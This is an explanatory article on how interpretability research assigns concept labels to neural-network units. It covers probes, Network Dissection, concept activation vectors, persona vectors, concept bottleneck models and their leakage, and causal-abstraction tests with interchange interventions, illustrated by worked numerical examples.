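# Imported and discovered concept labels in neural-network interpretability, and what causal tests show about them

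## What a concept label is and where it can come from

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. Instead of a programmer writing the rules inside those layers, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the outputs are good. Even the people who ran the training do not know at first what the settings compute. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out. Researchers in this field often report that a part of the network stands for a concept, such as a neuron for song titles or a direction for positive sentiment.

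The concept in such a report can come from two places. A researcher may start with a concept and look for its match inside the network, or may first split the network's activity into parts, with no concept in mind, and then work out what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach concept-based interpretability and the second reverse engineering. Many findings mix the two, so it takes some care to see at which step the concept came in.

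### Activations, units and concepts

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called the layer's activation for that input. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose a layer has only three and the word "wonderful" produces (2, 1, 4). Each position in the list belongs to one neuron, so the first neuron has the value 2, the second 1 and the third 4.

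Three numbers also define a point in three-dimensional space, and a researcher can look along any direction in that space, not only along the axes. A direction is an arrow that gives each neuron a weight. For example, the arrow (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length one. To find how far the activation (2, 1, 4) extends along it, we multiply matching entries and add the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2. Several directions together span a subspace, and two directions span a plane. A subspace suits a concept that one number cannot represent. For example, if a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, representing them takes two coordinates.

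Directions matter because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose training has left the toy layer representing praise along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and French text along (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The second neuron activates for both a compliment and a French recipe, so no single concept describes it, although each direction has a clear meaning. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts must share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept. The toy layer is such a case, with two concepts and three neurons.

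A unit is whatever part of the activations gets a label: a neuron, a direction, a subspace, or one entry in the large dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rebuilds activations from a few dictionary entries at a time.

"Concept" is harder to define, and papers disagree about it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned. Barez and colleagues define it as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", which people may or may not be able to name. Under this broader definition, a network can hold concepts that have no human word, and a method that always returns a word will misdescribe them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number inside a model, from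 a concept, which is a quality that an input has or lacks. They treat getting from one to the other as a separate task. A label is the result of that task, namely the concept, put in words or as a variable with values, that someone claims a unit stands for.

### Three decisions behind every label

Any labelled finding involves three decisions: how to delimit the unit, where to get its name, and what test should tie the name to the network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering in nearly the same way, into decomposition, description and validation. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that also separates these steps. One step learns units from activations, another attaches readable labels to them, and a further step estimates how much each unit matters for the predictions, so a user can change the labelling method and keep the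 units. When researchers start from a given concept, they have the name first and use it to delimit the unit.

A unit's value might be high whenever a text is positive even if the network makes no use of that unit. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given concept from activations, can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. To test for a causal connection, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the unit's value while the network runs and observe what happens to the output. In the toy layer, subtracting four times the praise direction from (2, 1, 4) gives (−0.4, −2.2, 4). The value along the direction drops from 2 to −2, everything at right angles to it stays the same, and the later layers use the altered list.

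The new value can also come from a different input, which is called an interchange intervention. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the inserted activations matter for the difference between the two prompts. The experiment doesn't test what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city.

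### One sentiment direction, found twice

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) illustrates all three decisions. The researchers looked for sentiment both with and without labels. They wrote template film reviews that describe a movie with an adjective, add a matching verb such as "enjoyed" or "hated", and leave the verdict for the model to complete. They recorded the model's activations at the adjectives.

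One of their methods averaged the activations of the adjectives labeled positive, did the same for those labeled negative, and subtracted one average from the other. They had chosen the name "sentiment" before computing this direction, and the labels alone determined which direction they got. If they had sorted the same adjectives into long and short ones, the same subtraction would have given a different direction.

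Another method, K-means clustering, split the activations into two groups without using labels. The direction is the line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. The algorithm only numbers the groups 0 and 1, so a person has to inspect their members to work out what separates them and which end of the direction is the good one.

The two directions were close. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, their cosine similarity was 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction had a similarity below 0.02 with either one. Tigges and colleagues interpret the directions as noisy approximations of a single direction. That is reasonable, though the two are still about 34 degrees apart.

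They ran the causal test on a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. They replaced the value along each direction with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment, and counted how often the model's preference flipped. They did this with their own template reviews and with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film-review sentences with human sentiment ratings. Each figure is the best result across layers.

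| How they found the direction | Used sentiment labels | Flipped, template reviews | Flipped, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | yes | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | yes | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | yes | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| K-means | no | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | no | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | no | 0.0% | 0.6% |

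K-means does surprisingly well without labels, scoring nine points below the difference of averages on the templates and less than three points below it on real reviews. Distributed alignment search stands out with the highest score. This is expected, because it is trained to find the direction whose replacement most changes the output, which is the effect the test measures.

K-means therefore discovered the unit but not its name, and the choice of data influenced what it discovered. Tigges and colleagues note that the K-means direction came from just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. Two clusters were most likely to separate those words by sentiment, whereas sixty adjectives of size and colour would probably have split along some other line. The choice of data also matters at larger scale. According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text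 generally lack a good unit for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one.

The name also roughly holds beyond the sixty adjectives. The researchers took words from random web text with extreme values along the K-means direction and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. The direction classified 78% of them correctly, against 80% for the difference of averages. These figures rely on a language model's judgments, which received only a cursory human check.

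Labelled data can also help researchers find a concept that a network learned without labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, with no sentiment labels. They then fitted a classifier to the network's activations on labelled reviews, looked at which neurons the classifier relied on, and found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. That neuron alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. Fixing its value at 1 made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced negative ones, though some of these contained positive sentences.

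### Imported and discovered labels

An imported label comes from a person, a dataset or another model and is fixed before or apart from the analysis of the network. A discovered label gets its content from that analysis. "Sentiment" on the K-means direction is an imported label on a discovered unit, which is a common combination. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder without labels on the activations of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. It then picks a name for each unit from a large outside vocabulary. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) names each discovered cluster after the best-matching entry in a prepared bank of concepts. Every cluster therefore gets a name, even if no entry fits it well, and several clusters may share the same name.

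A concept label can be discovered even though its name comes from human language. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer to the question at hand. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know beforehand that surprise predicts clicks on a headline. The analysis can still determine which existing word applies, to a degree that differs between methods.

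### What counts as the right answer

Checking a label requires ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the method under test. The phrase covers three quite different things.

A planted mechanism is a computation that researchers deliberately put into a network, for instance by setting the weights by hand or by compiling a small program into them, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. The researchers know the right label because they built the mechanism it describes, but such networks are small and artificial.

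Human annotation is a person's judgement about the input, such as the sentiment ratings in the Treebank. Feldhus and Kopf describe "ground-truth" concepts that researchers take from Wikipedia categories or from annotators. These concepts describe the text, but a network may process it in an entirely different way.

An output is what the network produces, like "Rome" in place of "Paris". Anyone can observe it directly, but different internal computations can lead to the same output.

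### From given lists to unlabelled dictionaries

The best-known early methods, Network Dissection (2017) and concept activation vectors (2018), started from a list of concepts defined by labelled images. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) call this approach closed-world in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*. Later, open-world methods for image models clustered a network's activations without a list. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of units from language models, far too many to name by hand, so they had other language models write the descriptions. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a concept can be spread over many neurons to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others.

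Researchers had good reason to move away from lists, which cannot reveal concepts that nobody thought to include. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Even a careful list of fish concepts, such as fins and scales, would have left out fingers. They also cite a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterward.

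Dropping the list creates a different risk, that the name someone invents afterwards is wrong. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events with dates, and in novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have labelled the neuron confidently. Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of sets drawn at random. Finding a pattern is therefore weak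 evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than a random direction.

Language models that name concepts can make the same mistake. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a cluster whose members share words but not meaning can still receive a plausible name, and that a language model acting as judge may approve it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

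The problem persists with newer units. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a unit in a small Qwen model whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a passage in which a chatbot explains that it is only an AI. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When the unit was steered moderately upwards, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. When it was steered strongly upwards, the disclaimers disappeared, although they should have become more common if the label were right.

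An imported concept label can be just as wrong when researchers attach it to a discovered unit. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested sparse-autoencoder units that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier work had taken as a sign that a unit encodes reasoning. They inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each unit into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate units. For the remaining candidates, they used a language model to help write non-reasoning passages that activated the units and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No unit met the criteria for the label "reasoning".

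## Matching a network's internals to a given list of concepts

A method that starts from given concepts needs examples that someone has already sorted, such as photographs with and without stripes, and looks for activations that match the sorting. Some concept on the list will nearly always fit best, even if none fits well, so researchers have added controls that rule out particular ways a poor match can look good.

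### Overlap with labelled image regions

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues labelled units in image classifiers by checking where in a picture each one responds. These networks apply the same filter at every position of an image, so each unit has a map of activations instead of a single number. The list of concepts came from Broden, a collection of images with labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel.

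For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. They enlarged each map to the size of its image, marked the pixels above the threshold, and compared them with the pixels labelled as a given concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both areas) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them)

Both counts cover the whole dataset. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and 600 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 600 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 0.5. Each unit receives the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low enough that an overlap of 70 pixels would pass in the example (70 ÷ 1,730 = 0.0405), although 93% of the unit's marked pixels would then lie outside any lamp.

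Among units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether arbitrary directions in a layer would match the listed concepts as well as individual neurons do. They randomly rotated a layer's 256 axes, which mixes the neurons together but preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts matched by at least one axis fell by 80%, so the individual neurons fit the list better than random directions did.

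Matching units to concepts doesn't tell us whether the network uses them as labelled. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection and adds that only a small fraction of units pass the 4% threshold, even in the network with the most matches. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) worry that scores this low could be due to chance. Their alternative, INVERT, measures how often a unit is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it, and this measure has a standard significance test.

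One comparison of Network Dissection and INVERT used output neurons, where the right label is the class that training assigned to the neuron. In three image classifiers, Network Dissection found the right class for about 19% of neurons and INVERT for 73% to 87%. In two networks whose outputs are maps of the image, Network Dissection reached 95%. Network Dissection seems to work well when a neuron responds at the place where the concept appears, and badly otherwise.

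### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The researcher trains the probe on labelled activations to set the weights, which define a direction, and measures how accurately it predicts the concept. More complex probes are small neural networks, which can find patterns that no single direction captures.

However, a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged 17. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.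 They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

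This explanation also shows a weakness of the control. If activations identify the word, a probe can use them to learn the random tags, so its control accuracy is not due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

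A good control therefore has to reproduce the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. As a control, the paper shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results beat this control, so position can't be the whole explanation.

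### Concept activation vectors

Probing does not show whether the information matters for the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to measure this, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The method uses images that show the concept, random images, and images from a class of interest, such as zebras. Some of their experiments used only 30 concept images, taken from a search engine.

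They train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept images from those of the random images. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two sets. For each zebra image x, they then compute how fast the zebra score h would change if the activation f(x) moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the class score rises with each neuron's activation. Suppose a layer has three neurons, these rates are (1, 0.5, −2), and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The sensitivity S(x) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × (−2) = 1, so moving towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If it is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8. A tiny positive S(x) counts as much as a large one.

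Any two sets of images yield some vector, even if neither has a theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. Both tests guard against scores that an arbitrary direction could have produced, but neither shows whether v represents the intended concept or something else the concept images share. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because chief executives in photographs wear suits.

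Later work found problems with the vector itself. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested it on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts are the only valid clues to their class. In one network, noise in the usual classifier-based vector made the influence of "wing" appear negative when it was actually positive. Vectors based on how activations vary with the concept gave the correct sign. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the vector as a random quantity because it depends on which concept images and comparison images the researcher draws.

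The calculation can be done without a list of concepts. Kowal and colleagues replace the concept images with clusters of image regions found without labels, and measure how much a cluster in one layer contributes to a cluster in a later layer.

### Directions from contrasting prompts

With language models, researchers can have the model produce the examples. In the persona-vector method of Chen and colleagues (2025), as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes it, the input is the name of a trait. A language model writes five pairs of opposed instructions, forty questions and a scoring guide for the trait. The model under study answers each question ten times under each instruction. A language model acting as judge then removes answers that don't match their instruction. For the rest, the researchers average the activations over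 the words of each answer and compute:

persona vector = mean over answers with the trait − mean over answers without it

This is the same difference of averages that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. Here the concept's name is used even earlier, because it determines the instructions, the questions and the judge's criteria.

The procedure is easy to repeat, so the lists of traits have grown. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computes vectors for 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts with 240, including "acerbic" and "speculative". Some traits are dropped because the instructions don't change the model's answers enough. For the rest, the subtraction always gives a vector, whether or not the model represents the trait as a single thing. Adding that vector to the activations can change the model's answers, but whether this shows that the vector matches the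 trait's name is a separate question.

The judge checks that the answers differ in the trait, but reckless advice might also be shorter or less formal than cautious advice, and the average would include those differences. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore compares persona contrasts, such as a reckless against a cautious writer, with contrasts of style and topic. The paired persona descriptions have matching lengths. An earlier version used a single style pair, formal against casual, in every subject area, which made the style directions from different areas look artificially alike. With twelve varied pairs, the style directions were still more alike across areas than the persona directions. Similarity across subject areas is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents character rather than writing style.

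### Concepts built into the network

Researchers can also train a network to use a given list of concepts, rather than search for them after training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two parts. The first predicts the listed concepts from an image, and the second predicts the final answer from those concept scores alone. For knee x-rays, the list had ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. For bird photographs, it had 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the answer was one of 200 species.

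The two parts can be trained in three ways. In the independent version, the second part learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the first part's predictions. In the joint version, both parts learn together and minimise the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets the concepts' weight. The joint version identified the bird species correctly 80.1% of the time, close to an ordinary network's 82.5%, and predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly. A user can also correct a concept score by hand and see how the answer changes. These corrections improved accuracy.

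A bottleneck does not guarantee that the answer depends only on the listed concepts. Suppose a score of 0.83 for "curved beak" usually goes with one species and 0.91 with another. Both scores mean the beak is curved, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines a concept score as leaking task information when it contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference in the example, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), an early study of the problem, warns that leakage may persist.

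Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how accurately bird species should be predictable from their attributes alone. They trained classifiers on the human annotations for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, while widely used bottleneck models score above 70%. Some of this gap has causes other than leakage. Only one annotator labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a graded score can carry real visual evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

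They then tried to predict the species from a trained model's concept scores alone. In concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, the scores alone predicted the species with 69.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the full model. The gap was wider when they trained on the annotations of individual photographs, at 52.2% compared with 67.5%. The full model must therefore be using information outside the scores that a user sees.

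Other tests for leakage miss some cases. One replaces all of a model's concept scores with the true values and checks whether accuracy falls below what the true concepts allow. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) concludes that a fall always indicates leakage, but that leakage can occur without one. Direct measures of information can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one design, but that design predicts the answer from the image, so it doesn't need to pass information through its concepts.

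### Bottlenecks with the wrong names

Annotating concepts is expensive, so many later bottlenecks add a layer of concept scores to a finished network, using labels from another dataset or another model. People often judge these bottlenecks by how well they classify images, but accuracy is weak evidence that the concept names are correct. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bottleneck of random directions can classify nearly as well. Each random score is a weighted sum of the original activations. With as many scores as activations, a classifier can generally reconstruct the activations, whatever the scores are called. Real activations tend to vary along far fewer dimensions than they have numbers, so fewer scores suffice. On a standard image benchmark, bottlenecks with named concepts only marginally outperformed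 random ones of the same size.

A direct check of the concept names used synthetic images of single objects with known shapes, colours and textures, so the ground truth annotates the images rather than the network. The check compared a classifier trained on the concept scores with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores correct | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
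|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row because it learns to use the scores whatever they measure. Random labelling errors do little harm because they largely cancel out in training, but systematic errors, such as reporting a boat wherever the model detects water, don't cancel. The fixed rule does barely better than guessing among the 36 classes, even though the detector scores 85%. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often failed to report concepts that were present. A detector that mostly reports "absent" can still be right most of the time when few concepts apply to each image.

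### A tail concept that depends on the head

A concept's score can also be accurate without depending on that concept. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy bird annotations by majority vote. If most photographs of a species had the label "black wings", every photograph of that species got it, even if the wings were out of view. A network that recognises a species by its head can therefore predict the correct label for its tail. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority-vote labels agree with the individual annotations only about 82% of the time.

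They tested for this with a network in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could locate the evidence exactly. With the majority-vote labels, the patch was near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Most scores for bodies, wings and tails came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the scores of other concepts, blurring the corresponding part lowered them by only 0.135.

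A control with random labels would not catch this, since the head predicts the tail far better than chance. The problem matters in practice when someone looks at the tail and corrects its score. The second part of the network has learned to use that score as evidence about the species, so the correction may not have the intended effect. Training on the annotations of individual photographs raised the share for body concepts to 46%, but the share for tail concepts still reached only 8%. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) recommends training data in which concepts don't always occur together, because otherwise the network can't learn to distinguish them.

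### When the right concept is not on the list

In one scene classifier, Network Dissection labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". To see how this can happen, suppose the list of concepts includes crosswalks and staircases but not horizontal lines, and the unit marks 20,000 pixels in total.

| Concept | Pixels with the concept | Pixels in both areas | Union | IoU |
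|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 12,000 | 1,500 | 30,500 | 0.049 |
| Staircase | 10,000 | 1,000 | 29,000 | 0.034 |
| Horizontal lines (not on the list) | 30,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 0.429 |

"Crosswalk" has the highest score and passes the 0.04 threshold, although over 92% of the unit's pixels lie outside crosswalks. The score doesn't show that the list lacked a much better label. With a higher threshold, the unit would have no label, which is less misleading but also less informative. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) involves the same choice with a newer method. It uses a model such as CLIP to compare images that activate a neuron with a preset list of concepts, and assigns the neuron the nearest concept, or none if the similarity is too low.

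One remedy is a longer list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses models that can outline any concept a user names, so it needs no fixed set of annotations. In one group of activations, the average IoU rose from 0.193 with a closed list to as much as 0.276, depending on the outlining model. With the model that reached 0.276, though, detection accuracy fell from 0.385 to 0.370.

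Lists written by language models also have the opposite fault of including concepts that the data cannot show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" among the concepts proposed for photographs of skin lesions. They instead extract units from the network with a sparse autoencoder and have GPT-4.1 name them from example images. They treat each name as a hypothesis about its unit, so they have GPT-4.1 annotate images for the named concept and train a new bottleneck on those annotations.

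## Aligning a network with a given causal model

A causal model can show how concepts depend on one another, which a list of concepts leaves out. It can describe both how a network computes a concept and how the network uses that concept afterwards. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network compares two objects and then uses the result. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by checking whether the network and the causal model respond alike to interventions.

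### Writing a hypothesis as a causal model

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract reasoning. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "false" if only one pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, but pigeons so far have not.

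The obvious way to solve it is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two verdicts. A causal model makes this precise. It consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule that computes each variable from others. With whole numbers as the objects, the model looks like this:

| Variable | Possible values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 0 to 9 | the four input numbers |
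| B1 | true, false | true if A1 = A2 |
| B2 | true, false | true if A3 = A4 |
| C (the answer) | true, false | true if B1 = B2 |

For the input (5, 5, 2, 7), B1 is true and B2 is false, so C is false. To intervene on the model, we override one of its rules. If we fix B1 at false, it no longer depends on the input, but the rule for C still applies. B1 and B2 are now both false, so C becomes true.

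B1 and B2 make the hypothesis worth testing, because a table of the answers to all 10,000 inputs would give the same outputs without comparing anything.

### A network built to compare pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a planted mechanism for this task, a small network with hand-set weights. The four neurons in its first hidden layer compute differences and replace negative results with zero:

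h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)  h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)  h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If the numbers in a pair are equal, both of its neurons are zero. Otherwise, one neuron equals the gap between the numbers and the other is zero. The gap in the first pair is therefore a = h1 + h2, and the gap in the second is b = h3 + h4.

The next layer also has four neurons, which compute max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output neuron adds them up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and again replaces a negative result with zero:

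y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

The network's answer is "true" if y is zero and "false" if y is positive. When both pairs match, a and b are zero and so is y. When only one pair matches, y is 0.01 times the gap in the other pair, which is positive. When both pairs differ, the subtracted terms add up to more than |a − b|, so y is zero. This last result requires the larger gap to be at most 199 times the smaller one, which always holds for whole numbers from 0 to 9.

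The minus signs are essential. With +0.99 in both places, the input (1, 2, 3, 4) would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer, "false", although both pairs differ. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the same two terms.

### What "implements" means

An alignment map connects the causal model to the network. It assigns each variable a group of neurons and translates the values of those neurons into a value of the variable. Here B1 is assigned h1 and h2, B2 is assigned h3 and h4, and each variable is "true" when its two neurons have equal values. The groups cannot overlap, but neurons can remain unassigned, like the four in the second hidden layer.

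The causal model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate its state into the model's variables. In the other, we translate the intervention itself, apply it to the causal model, and run that. As an equation:

τ(network after intervention i) = causal model after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat this kind of relation as necessary for saying that a network implements a computation, but leave open whether it is sufficient.

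Inputs and outputs are easy to translate, since we know what we fed in and how we read the answer. Activations in the middle of the network are harder, because nothing in a pair such as (0, 5) marks it as "unequal". *Causal Abstraction* gives the usual solution. We take an input that produces those activations, run the causal model on it, and copy the variable's value, so (0, 5) counts as "unequal" if the causal model computes "unequal" for that input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activations but different values in the causal model, in which case the model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

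Copying values this way also limits the test to activations that some input produces. For example, no input to the small network gives h1 = h2 = 2. If we forced the neurons to those values, the translation would map them to "equal", but the later layers would produce the output for a gap of 4. The definition does not count this mismatch because it never occurs in normal operation.

### Swapping one pair's hidden values

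For an interchange intervention, we run the small network on the base input (5, 5, 2, 7) but replace the values of h1 and h2 with those from the source input (3, 1, 4, 4).

| Run | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Gaps a and b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 5, 2, 7) | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0 and 5 | 0.05 | false |
| Source (3, 1, 4, 4) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.02 | false |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | 2, 0, 0, 5 | 2 and 5 | 0 | true |

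In the last row, |a − b| is 3 and the subtracted terms add up to 6.93, so the sum is −3.93 and y is zero. The causal model predicts the same answer, because B1 takes the value "false" from the source, B2 is "false" in the base, and C is true when the two are equal. Neither original run gives the answer "true", so the intervention can't simply have copied the source's answer.

There are 10,000 possible bases and 10,000 possible sources, which makes 100 million swaps of B1, but we don't need to run them all. Since h1 and h2 depend only on the first pair, the swap above produces exactly the hidden layer of the input (3, 1, 2, 7). Every other swap also produces the hidden layer of some input, and the network answers every input correctly. For the larger version, whose inputs are drawn from three shapes instead of ten numbers, *Causal Abstraction* comes with code that checks the swaps one by one.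 Swapping one verdict gives 6,561 base–source pairs, and swapping each verdict from its own source gives 531,441 combinations.

Networks that learned a task from data rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer) ÷ (swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. For the correct alignment of the small network, IIA is 100%.

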